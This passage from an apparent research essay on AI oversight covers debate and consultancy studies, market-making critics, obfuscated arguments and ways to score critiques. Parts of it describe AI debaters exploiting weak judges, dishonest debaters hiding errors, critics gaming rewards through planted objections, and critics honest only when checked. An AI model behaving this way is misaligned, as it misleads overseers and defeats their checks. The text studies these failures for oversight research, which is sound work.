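| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59.3% → 64.3% | +6.9 | 0.25 |

Debate moved both groups towards the truth by about the same amount. The skeptical group's gain from consultancy could easily be due to chance, and the mainstream group's loss is borderline significant. If a confidence of 0 means having no idea and 100 means certainty, a shift of 15 is only about 7.5 percentage points of credence.

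The paper's abstract reports a 15.2% improvement in accuracy for mainstream judges. This is debate's lead over consultancy in final accuracy, and about half of it came from consultancy making these judges less accurate. Among skeptical judges, the lead was 4.7 points. The text describes that lead as not significant (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

Debate did better than consultancy almost entirely because judges who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it. The reported percentages imply that these judges abandoned it 15% of the time after a debate and 31% after a consultancy, while judges who started with the wrong answer ended with the right one 45% of the time after a debate and 46% after a consultancy. So when judges changed their answer, they moved to the right one 63% of the time after a debate and 48% after a consultancy.

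The consultancies also show that a judge's change of mind is only weak evidence that a lone advocate is right. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if the consultant was wrong. A switch therefore multiplied the odds that the consultant was right by only about 1.5. Wrong consultants talked mainstream judges out of a right answer 61% of the time, compared with 39% for skeptical judges.

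Judges remained overconfident in both formats. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so judges did barely better than that after debates and clearly worse after consultancies. The same 68 people produced all 896 sessions, so the evidence is weaker than 896 independent sessions would be.

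Carro and colleagues showed each person only one debate or consultancy to avoid repeated judging. They used little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and had Claude Opus 4.5 play the advocates. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Part of the gain from debate may be due to where the judges started. A group that starts at 41% on a question with two possible answers would tend to rise towards 50% even if its members answered again at random. Two other groups, which read a debate before discussing it with others, rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate probably helps, but by less than 16 points.

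Language models were less reliable judges. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human readers with a model therefore can't assume that debate will improve the model's judgments.

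### Paying a critic for the reader's final belief

A debate needs two advocates. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a version in which one critic has reasons to argue for both sides. A second model, the predictor, estimates what the reader will believe at the end of the process. Training on a yes-or-no question goes like this:

1. The predictor states the probability that the reader will finally assign to "yes".
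2. The critic writes an argument, choosing whichever one will change that prediction most.
3. The predictor sees the argument and predicts again. The critic's reward is the distance between the two predictions.
4. These steps repeat until the prediction stops changing. The reader then considers all the arguments and gives a credence, and training moves each of the earlier predictions closer to it.

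Suppose the predictor starts at 0.50 on whether the alignment researcher's proposal will work. An objection that misdescribes the proposal lowers the prediction to 0.30, which earns the critic 0.20. In the next round, the critic can earn 0.25 if exposing the misdescription raises the prediction to 0.55. After enough such cases, the predictor expects the critic to expose the misdescription and hardly reacts to the original objection, so such objections no longer earn much. An ordinary reward for credence shifts would have rewarded the critic for the reader's first reaction.

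The critic must try to maximize only its reward for the current round. Hubinger notes that a critic that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more rewards. It could also raise the bad objection so that it could refute it later, earning 0.45 even though the prediction would end up almost where it started.

Hubinger compares the setup to a prediction market in which traders can influence the outcome. If traders could profit by moving the price and it still holds steady, it must already reflect everything they could do to move it. Similarly, a stable prediction is meant to be the belief the reader would hold after hearing every relevant argument, because the critic can no longer find one that would move it in either direction. After training, the developers discard the critic and use the predictor to answer questions.

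A belief that no argument can change may still be false. Hubinger acknowledges that some false arguments might convince people more than any true ones, even after they have heard every counterargument. A commenter imagined an argument that persuades the reader to ignore everything that follows, which would also make the prediction stable. The critic may also not know the fact that would change the reader's mind. On some questions the prediction may never settle, because the critic could say something to shift any answer.

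The prediction may also take far too long to converge. Another commenter asked what would happen if someone in 1690 used the method to decide whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people still dispute centuries later. If training stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the prediction would mostly reflect that person's background beliefs. Hubinger would wait for the prediction to converge, but says he can't tell how the predictor would handle questions that take longer than any in its training.

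### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. But Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that certainly contains an error neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has factored it. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but she can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are. She can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her proof.

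Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone in practice, because the two arguments look so different. But for the physics questions they studied, they could construct dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. A dishonest debater does this by choosing many supporting claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and there are ten independent claims of this kind, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. Yet each sounds reasonable, and the honest debater doesn't know which to attack.

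The judge can't solve this by reading the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI system's own version of a computation is short, the version people can check may be too long for the system to write out. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may only be trustworthy for arguments that are small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to still hold despite a few flaws.

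Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability for each part instead of having to name the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. In the RSA example, the estimator could give both statements middling probabilities. If the prover didn't know where the factors were either, it couldn't reliably show that these estimates were wrong.

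The protocol's guarantee holds only if the right answer has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates are slightly off. Long chains of reasoning often fail this condition. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument gets a probability of only 37%, even if every step is in fact true. Barnes and Christiano found that judges of their honest physics arguments often had to be at least 99% confident in individual steps, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

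Recent experiments train the debaters, which gives dishonest strategies more chance to appear. Carro and colleagues describe two such experiments from 2026. In one, training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight methods by Engels and colleagues (2025). Debate did best at a given gap in ability between judge and debater, but all four methods did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

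### When there is nothing to quote

In all of these accuracy experiments, somebody knew the answers, and the debaters could often quote a text or scientific papers. On conceptual questions, an opponent can still correct a critic who misdescribes the proposal, cites a result that doesn't exist or leaves out an important consideration. Omission was the biggest problem in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, so such corrections could account for much of debate's benefit. If the objection to the alignment proposal left out experiments in which honesty did carry over, a defender would have good reason to mention them.

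The defender can do less about an error that both advocates share. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 result by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody knows whether AI systems are better than alignment researchers at judging whether honesty will carry over to future models. If they aren't, a debate between AI systems may still uncover careless mistakes, but gives the researcher little reason to think the winning side is right.

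Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more conclusions than they can defend with explicit steps a layperson could check, because much of their confidence comes from experience. In a debate about such a conclusion, the side that is right may have to defend a long, fragile argument instead of giving its real reason, and could lose to an opponent whose case is easier to put into words. The problem is smaller when the judge is an expert who shares that experience, though an alignment researcher's experience is largely untested.

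An adversarial format may also be wrong for these questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the advocates work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler cruxes that the judge can verify. It reports that this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. For the alignment proposal, the crux might be whether a model can tell which of its answers people will check, and researchers could test that on existing models. If the crux is an intuition about how minds generalize, the judge can't verify it, and her final credence will depend mainly on whether she shares it.

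## Which experiments can separate a persuasive critic from a correct one?

Many critiques will never be rebutted, but researchers can test a critic without an opponent by using questions with known answers. They have the critic attack both positions known to be flawed and positions known to be sound, always as convincingly as it can, and record how far readers' credence falls in each group. The critic's discrimination is the average fall for flawed positions minus the average fall for sound ones. A critic that lowers credence equally in both groups scores zero, however persuasive it is.

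Suppose two critics each attack a hundred positions, half of them flawed:

| Percentage points | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in credence when the critic is right | 30 | 15 |
| Drop in credence when the critic is wrong | 25 | 3 |
| Average drop | 27.5 | 9 |
| Discrimination | 5 | 12 |
| Average net movement towards the truth | 2.5 | 6 |

A contest that rewarded critics for changing minds would give the prize to A. But a drop brings readers closer to the truth only if the position is flawed, so A's wrong critiques cancel most of the benefit of its right ones. A's net movement toward the truth is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 25 = 2.5, while B's is 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 3 = 6. When half the positions are flawed, net movement is half the discrimination.

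With any other mix, the two measures can rank A and B differently. If *q* is the share of flawed positions, net movement is 55*q* − 25 for A and 18*q* − 3 for B, so A scores higher than B when *q* is above about 59%.

| Share of positions that are flawed | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −14 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 6 |
| 80% | 19 | 11.4 |

In a field where four out of five proposals fail, A's readers would end up closer to the truth than B's, but this doesn't make A good at telling which proposals fail. Someone who wrote "most proposals in this field fail" under every proposal, and lowered credence by 30 points each time, would achieve a net movement of 18 points with no discrimination. Nearly all of A's advantage comes from correcting readers who started out too optimistic, and one sentence about the failure rate could do the same. So it makes sense to report discrimination together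 with the net movement expected at the failure rate of the field where people will use the critic.

### Discrimination close to zero

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a closely related measure, the agent score difference. An AI agent argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and the score is

log *p*(true answer, after hearing it defended) − log *p*(false answer, after hearing it defended)

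If the judge gives these answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The researchers prefer this score to measuring how often the judge is right, because a judge who believed everything would look excellent if the agent could choose its answer and usually chose correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, picked the correct answer to grade-school math problems more than 90% of the time. Similarly, a critic that can choose its targets may attack mostly flawed positions, and the changes it causes in expert opinion will look justified until something rewards it for attacking sound ones. The researchers therefore have to assign the targets.

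In one small experiment, with 100 math problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, hearing one side's argument did not increase the advantage that the judge's initial opinion gave the right answer. The version of the score used works out as twice the difference between the two probabilities, so the result implies that the judge moved no further towards right answers than towards wrong ones. When the judge could also question the agent, it moved further towards wrong answers. This may be partly because a judge who already gives the right answer 80% can move only 20 points towards it, but 80 points away. An experiment on critics should use flawed and sound positions that readers initially find equally credible, or compare changes in log odds.

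Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closer to a fair comparison with human readers. They asked 123 psychology students 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. In the key trial, GPT-4.5 argued against an answer the student was unsure of, and the student's answer was wrong about half the time. Confidence moved towards the model's answer by 29 points when the model was right and 37 when it was wrong. The difference wasn't significant, and the reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −20 to +5 points for discrimination, the first shift minus the second. Across the project's four experiments, correct arguments were more persuasive than incorrect ones only with participants who were already very confident. That is mildly encouraging for expert panels, if the experts' confidence is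 well founded.

The average change in belief can also hide a difference between correct and incorrect arguments. Costello and colleagues had a model argue for and against conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false. On average, it raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against one, so the average shift was not evidence that the model was right. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A shift that large was therefore some evidence that the model was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

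### Controls and what they remove

If readers lose 25 points of confidence after a wrong critique, the critic may be good at making bad objections look good, or the readers may lose confidence after any objection. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with a placebo critique, which sounds plausible but contains no real objection. If the placebo lowers confidence by 22 points, critic A's wrong critiques add only 3, and most of the drop comes from the readers' tendency to react to any critique. If the placebo lowers confidence by 2 points, A's false objections are themselves persuasive. Subtracting the placebo's effect from both of A's figures leaves the difference between them, A's discrimination, at 5 points, so the placebo helps to explain a poor result but doesn't correct it.

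*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a placebo to test whether explanations help people judge how large the error in a model's prediction is. Some participants read an explanation of that prediction, some read a placebo explanation written for a different one, and some read none. Accuracy was 47.9%, 45.8% and 45.0% respectively, with no significant differences. Both kinds of explanation seemed to raise confidence, though the placebo's effect just missed significance (p = 0.051), and the two didn't differ significantly. This placebo would be easy to copy for critiques by swapping them among proposals, but the proposals would have to be very similar, or readers would notice that the critique was about something else.

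Rewriting all the critiques in the same style and at the same length removes differences in fluency and tone, along with clues to the critic's own doubts. A critic might write more hesitantly when it is wrong, which would help readers who notice to tell correct critiques from incorrect ones, but a critic trained on their reactions would soon stop hesitating. Readers' accuracy on rewritten critiques is therefore a better guide to how well they would do after such training. Someone has to check that the rewriter hasn't repaired a bad argument or spoiled a good one. A plausible but mistaken idea will also stay plausible however it is worded, as the tests of a trained judge on reworded critiques suggested.

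The critic's reputation can have a large effect. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the same model moved students by 48 points if it had been right in four earlier conversations and by 19 if it had been wrong in all four. Hiding the source removes this effect only if readers can't work out that one critic wrote all the critiques. Readers also shouldn't learn which positions were flawed until the end, or they will start reacting to the critic's record.

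Checking facts and quotations removes invented evidence, and the conspiracy experiments show how much this can help. Standard GPT-4o lowered belief in the theories by 12.9 points when it argued against them and raised it by 11.9 points when it argued for them, so the true side had an advantage of 1 point. When Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate information, it lowered belief by 11.0 points and raised it by 4.6, an advantage of 6.4 points. The comparison is approximate because the two versions had different participants.

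*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) is stricter and requires every critique to include a "witness", evidence that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. If the claim is that an answer is wrong, the witness could be a counterexample or an internal contradiction. A critic can also claim that a question is ambiguous, by giving two incompatible readings, or that an answer omits too much to be checked. Part of the objection to the alignment proposal could pass such a test, because the critic could quote the proposed training rule and show that a model honest only under observation would earn the same reward. Nobody can yet verify whether a model would learn to behave that way.

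If the position's author can reply before readers give their final credence, shifts caused by a misreading or an omission should shrink. Peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives some idea of how replies affect reviewers' scores. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), 75–81% of scores in 2024 and 2025 stayed the same after the authors replied, 17–23% rose, and about 1% fell. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that replies with evidence were more likely to raise scores than vague ones, and that disagreement among reviewers fell by 9–10%. But the other reviewers' scores also strongly predicted which reviewers would change theirs, so some of the changes may be due to conformity.

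Authors defend bad papers too, and nobody knows which of the higher scores were deserved. Using positions already known to be sound or flawed would make this measurable. If replies cut the drop caused by critic A from 25 points to 10 for sound positions, but only from 30 to 26 for flawed ones, the critic's discrimination (the difference between the two drops) rises from 5 points to 16. If replies restore 12 points in both cases, discrimination stays at 5, and the authors are only being persuasive too. A single reply also takes much less work than a full debate between opposing advocates.

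Finally, the experiment should ask readers to name the flaw that changed their opinion. A critic can attack a flawed position for a worthless reason, as in the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise, and an experiment that records only whether the position was flawed would count that critique as right. Comparing the flaw readers name with the known flaw would reveal the mistake. Asking readers to rate the quality of the argument would not be enough, because in the first conspiracy experiment people rated the arguments for the theories higher on average (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84).

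### Collections of known flaws

These experiments need a supply of positions whose flaws experts have already identified. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets for this kind of research:

| Dataset | Size | Subject | Where the flaws came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions | Mathematics, physics, engineering, computing, finance | GPT-4 put an error into an expert's solution, and the researchers reviewed it |
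| Adversarial MedQA | 319 questions | Medicine | GPT-4's own mistakes, which two clinicians explained |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 questions | Biology, chemistry, physics | Experts, mostly with PhDs, reviewed and usually revised deceptive solutions drafted by GPT-4 |
| CELS | 452 arguments | Law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to each question, and at least two people with relevant expertise marked every sentence |
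| Python650 | 648 programs | Programming contests | GPT-4 put a bug into half the programs, and two programmers checked each one |

Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and could search the internet. The researchers left 97 of the 319 questions out of their tests because neither clinician agreed with the official answer.

Five models from 2024 and early 2025 were tested on two tasks, saying whether a solution was flawed and identifying the error. The best models did about equally well on the first task but differed more on the second, where GPT-4o did much worse than the others on several datasets. On the medical questions, almost every model beat a single clinician, who classified 58% of the solutions correctly and identified 34% of the errors. Experts clearly beat every model only in Lojban, where they classified 92% of sentences correctly and identified 87%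 of the errors.

Python650 is the closest to a ready-made test of discrimination, because it includes an argument for and an argument against every program, working or not. Its annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the correct verdict. Experts' descriptions of the fault matched the reference description 60% of the time for arguments with the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time for faulty arguments with the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues think some of this mismatch reflects real ambiguity about what the fault is. Either way, asking readers to name the flaw will be least reliable for faulty arguments with the right verdict, which are the cases where it matters most.

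The medical dataset also shows why readers shouldn't know how many positions are flawed. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, while the others' hardly changed.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses harder material than earlier studies, drawn from three collections of mathematical solutions. Putnam100 includes 50 official solutions to Putnam competition problems, along with language-model solutions that human experts confirmed to be wrong. Hard2Verify has 200 model-written solutions to 79 problems, with 1,860 expert labels on individual steps. The third collection is based on 20 problems from a set called First Proof.

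Even expert labels contain mistakes. When the researchers rechecked Hard2Verify, they found that five of the 42 solutions with no step marked wrong contained a false step or lacked a necessary one. If 12% of the "sound" positions in an experiment are flawed, critic B's discrimination will appear to be 10.6 instead of 12, because being right about them counts against it.

*RPCBench* (2026) uses matched pairs, which also keep the topic and wording nearly constant. It has 400 requests for recommendations, each in a clean version and a version with one faulty premise. Across 11 models, 49% of responses to the faulty versions caught the problem, and 0.55% of responses to the clean versions reported a problem that wasn't there. Without the clean versions, the test couldn't have ruled out that the models were simply criticizing everything.

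These models were free to find no fault, however, whereas the critics in a discrimination test have to attack. The first kind of test measures how often a critic volunteers a false objection, and the second measures how convincing its false objections are. *Counsel* (2026) addresses how often critics raise false objections. Its annotators judged whether models reviewing the work of AI agents had located errors correctly and explained them soundly. They looked only at work in which a model had flagged an error, so the dataset is better for studying false alarms than missed errors.

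### Would the result hold where nobody can check?

Unlike these collections, the alignment researcher's question has no answer yet. Critic B might have a discrimination of 12 on programs and proofs but zero on proposals like hers.

The best reason for optimism is that arguments in different fields go wrong in similar ways. *CritICL* (2026) used critiques of small models' typical mistakes to help other models solve problems. On mathematics, the models scored an average of 59.7 with critiques from mathematics and 58.4 with critiques from science questions. *CritICL* suggests that fields share faults such as wrong assumptions, missing constraints and skipped steps, which also occur in conceptual arguments.

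Critic training also seems to carry over partly to other domains. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that a small model trained partly on critiques of code gained 6.1 points on logic puzzles. In *RefCritic* (2025), a critic trained on mathematics raised another model's score on programming tasks from 51.0% to 54.1%, while an untrained critic raised it to 52.4%. The gains were larger in mathematics. Carlsmith suggests a more indirect route, in which AI systems could do a great deal of alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof, and the results could help make the conceptual part safe to automate.

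These transfers are all between checkable fields, and they test whether the critic can find flaws. But a critic may also make an objection it knows is wrong. The objection to the alignment proposal applies equally to the critic that raised it, because programs and proofs are where a critic would expect to be checked.

Bowkis and colleagues argue generally against relying on transfer. Their example is a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The tasks look similar, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training teaches the model little about honesty. Nobody can directly measure whether the skill has transferred, because nobody can grade the new task. They also doubt that models' success at writing is a good precedent, because people can judge writing fairly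 reliably and so could train models on it directly.

Critics behave differently even among fields where answers can be checked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that critics almost never invented objections to correct answers on ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, but did so repeatedly on programming contests, where they traced the program's steps incorrectly and then explained why the result was a bug. A test on the puzzles alone would have missed this. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that letting a model reason at length usually didn't improve its ratings of conceptual arguments. Such reasoning had brought rapid progress in code and mathematics, so judging conceptual arguments may also depend on something else.

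The way readers respond to a critic may not transfer either. Jones and colleagues found that participants learned to distrust a consistently wrong model only if they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently right model 38%. A good record can also make a model's false answers more persuasive. After four correct answers, the model persuaded students of a false one 96% of the time, compared with 71% after a mixed record, though each figure is based on fewer than 25 people. If a critic earned readers' trust on programs and proofs, its unsound objections to the alignment proposal might persuade more of them.

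Researchers can still partly test transfer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. For example, laypeople could read critiques of the surgical arguments in CELS, with doctors' annotations supplying the answers. The laypeople would then be in the same position as experts facing conceptual questions. If several critics rank in roughly the same order by discrimination on code, law and surgery, that is some reason to expect the ranking to hold a little beyond those fields. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research that finished after the model's training data ended, so that the question was still open for everyone whose writing the model learned from.

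Either test could include a condition that tells the critic nobody will ever check its claims. A sharp fall in discrimination would be strong evidence that the critic's good behavior depends on being checked. If discrimination didn't fall, the critic might be reliable, or might not have believed what it was told.

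## How is an old shift scored once the answer is known?

Some questions that nobody can check today will have answers within a few years. Researchers can record how far a critique moves its readers now, and later work out whether it moved them closer to the truth. The questions are then open for the critic and for every reader, unlike programs and proofs with planted flaws. For the alignment researcher's proposal, the procedure could go like this:

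1. Register a claim and a rule for resolving it. "Honesty will carry over" is too vague to score. A usable claim might be that if a named team trains a model by her method and tells it that nobody will check its next 1,000 answers, at least 95% of them will be honest. The rule defines "honest", names a referee, and cancels the question if the team hasn't run the test by the end of 2028.
2. Ask readers for their credence in that exact claim. She answers 0.70.
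3. Give them the critique and ask again. She answers 0.40.
4. Wait for the result.
5. Grade both credences against it. The score gain is the improvement from the first grade to the second.

The first step rules out many conceptual questions and narrows others. The registered claim is about a model that exists by 2028, while the researcher cares about much more capable models.

When no outside referee can settle a question, *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm* (2023) uses the experts' own reports of whether the outcome was yes or no. For critiques, this would again make it hard to tell persuasion from correctness, because the experts a critic had convinced would also be the referees.

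### Grading the two credences

The Brier version uses the squared difference between a credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The logarithmic version uses the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

Brier gain = (outcome − credence before)² − (outcome − credence after)²

Log gain = ln(probability of the right answer after) − ln(probability of the right answer before)

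For the researcher's drop from 0.70 to 0.40, these give:

| | Brier gain | Log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claim proves false | 0.70² − 0.40² = +0.33 | ln(0.60/0.30) = +0.69 |
| Claim proves true | 0.30² − 0.60² = −0.27 | ln(0.40/0.70) = −0.56 |

The Brier and logarithmic versions differ most near certainty. If the critique had moved her probability to 0.01 and the claim then proved true, her Brier gain would be −0.89 and her log gain −4.25. That log loss would cancel the log gains from six successes like the one in the table.

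Both versions rest on proper scoring rules. Michael and colleagues define a rule as proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by reporting something other than their real belief. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that the rule used by the forecasting site Good Judgment Open isn't proper. Someone with correct beliefs can sometimes expect a better score there by entering a probability much higher than they believe.

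Even with a proper rule, a study shouldn't pay readers for the gain itself. If the researcher believed 0.70 but wrote 0 on the first form, her expected Brier gain would rise by 0.49, because the false answer would worsen her expected first score. Paying her for the accuracy of each credence separately removes the incentive to misreport.

### The break-even point

Suppose that among all the registered claims on which readers go from 0.70 to 0.40, a share *q* prove true. This is the most useful sense in which one such claim has a "real probability". A reader who states a credence *p* on these claims can expect an average squared gap of

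*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

As Sempere and Lawsen show, even a forecaster who knows *q* exactly can't get below the first term. But it is the same before and after the critique, so it cancels:

expected Brier gain = (credence before − *q*)² − (credence after − *q*)²

The expected gain is therefore positive only if the new credence is nearer to *q* than the old one. For a move from 0.70 to 0.40, the break-even value of *q* is the midpoint, 0.55 (0.553 for the log gain). If 60% of such claims prove true, readers were right to lower their credence but went too far, and they lose 0.03 on average. A smaller drop, to 0.60, would have gained them 0.01.

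### How many questions does it take?

If such claims are true 45% of the time, the mean gain is 0.55 × 0.33 − 0.45 × 0.27 = 0.06. Each case produces a gain of either +0.33 or −0.27, so the standard deviation is 0.60 × √(0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.30, five times the mean. The average over *n* independent questions has a standard error of 0.30/√*n*, so a mean of 0.06 is two standard errors above zero when *n* is about 100.

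A study of that size would still have only an even chance of clearing the bar, since its average will come out below 0.06 about half the time. For an 80% chance it would need about 200 questions. The number also depends heavily on how wrong the readers were to begin with:

| Share of claims that prove true | Mean Brier gain | Questions needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 | 14 |
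| 40% | 0.09 | 43 |
| 45% | 0.06 | 99 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 400 |

Critiques that cause larger shifts wouldn't necessarily shorten the study, because the noise grows along with the gain. The study's length depends on how far *q* lies from the midpoint between the old and new credences.

Adding readers would not help much either, because a hundred people who read the same critique are all scored against the same answer and so supply only one case. Answers to different questions can also be correlated. If ten groups of ten questions each have a correlation of 0.2 between answers within a group, the 100 questions are worth only about 36 independent ones. Answers to ten questions about the same new model could easily be this correlated.

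Forecasting projects have handled this many questions. In *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016) describe a market on foreign events that ran from 2011 to 2013 with about 100 claims at a time. They also describe plans for a successor with about 1,000 claims on science and technology. But judging a critique takes longer than entering a forecast, which can be done in a minute, because readers have to study an argument.

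### Hanson's market scoring rules

Paying people for improving an estimate is an established idea. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), proposed a market that always displays a current probability. Anyone can replace it with their own, and once the answer is known, that person receives the score of the new estimate minus the score of the previous one. Here are three traders in succession, paid by the Brier gain:

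| Trader | Change to the estimate | Payment if the claim is false | Payment if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 → 0.40 | +0.33 | −0.27 |
| B | 0.40 → 0.50 | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| C | 0.50 → 0.20 | +0.21 | −0.39 |
| Total | 0.70 → 0.20 | +0.45 | −0.55 |

Nobody can alter the estimate they inherit, so each trader does best by entering an honest one. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last estimates, however many people trade. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) works out the most a sponsor should expect to pay. At $1,000 per point of log score, this is $611 for a question that starts at 0.70, if 0.70 was a reasonable starting estimate.

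Traders also have to pay when they make the estimate worse, so Hanson requires a deposit. A contest that paid critics for gains and ignored their losses would encourage them to gamble. If readers already held the correct probability of 0.70, a critic that talked them down to 0.40 could still expect to collect 0.10 per question.

A critic who knows that a claim is false earns nothing until they persuade readers, whereas a trader with the same knowledge can enter 0.05 without explanation and collect the payment. In *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, Conitzer (2012) studies a market closer to critiquing, in which people hand over their information and the market calculates what it implies. He considers its strict form impractical because it is hard to imagine a mechanism that can turn a remark such as "the candidate's staff seem very motivated" into a probability.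 In a study of critiques, fallible human readers make that conversion.

### What would a critic paid by score gain write?

Suppose a critic gives the researcher's claim a 0.45 chance of being true and is rewarded according to the researcher's Brier gain. If it moves her from 0.70 to 0.45, its expected reward is 0.0625. If it exaggerates and moves her to 0.10, its expected reward is -0.06. The critic therefore does best when she ends up sharing its own credence, whereas a reward for the size of the drop would favor exaggeration. If the critic instead gave the claim a 0.85 chance, it would do best to defend the claim.

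The reward also discourages leaving things out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which a buyer of information starts with a credence of 0.10. One fact raises it to 0.40, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 0.20. If the seller's pay depends on how valuable the information seems to the buyer after she reads it, the seller earns more by hiding the second fact. The first fact alone is worth 0.31 and both together are worth 0.04, by the paper's definition of that value, measured in log score.

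Paying sellers by score gain reverses this. A seller who knows both facts puts the real chance at 0.20, so they expect to lose 0.05 by revealing only the first fact and to gain 0.04 by revealing both.

In *AI safety via market making*, a critic that plans ahead can release information in small pieces, or plant a bad argument in order to refute it later. Neither trick helps the critic here. The score gains from many small pieces add up to the gain from telling everything at once, and the critic loses points for the damage done by the bad argument.

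A critic could still gain from readers being misled if the loss fell on someone else. Suppose an anonymous text raises readers from 0.70 to 0.90 on a claim that will prove false. A critic that then brings them down to 0.40 scores 0.65, instead of the 0.33 it would have scored by moving them there from 0.70. Conitzer describes the same danger in markets, where a trader can mislead the others and then bet against the wrong price.

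Sempere and Lawsen cite a possible case from PredictIt, a political betting site. In 2017 a group called Delphi Analytica published a dubious poll that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. The pollster denied wanting to move the market. To guard against manipulation, a study should record readers' initial credences before any critic publishes and track everything each critic writes.

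Critics may also avoid some questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that forecasters who want a good average should skip questions on which they expect to do worse than their average so far. A critic rewarded for its average gain would likewise ignore claims on which it could help readers only a little. Rewarding total gain removes this incentive, and critics can't choose their questions if they are assigned.

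The long wait for answers makes score gain easier to use for testing a critic than for training one, since training needs thousands of rewards quickly. Developers could train on resolved questions, but a model that has read the answers would learn little about judging open questions.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a reward that requires no waiting. It values each contribution at the end of the exchange, in light of everything contributed. They also show how it can fail. If a true statement has a misleading rebuttal that is easy to make but very hard to answer, nobody will make the statement.

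### Right for the wrong reason

A score gain depends only on the reader's two credences and the answer, not on why the reader moved. A critic might tell the alignment researcher that her method must fail because computers can't understand what honesty is. If this moves her from 0.70 to 0.40 and the test then fails for a completely different reason, the critic still gains 0.33. If honesty carries over anyway, the original objection would lose its author 0.27, even if it was a good one given everything known at the time.

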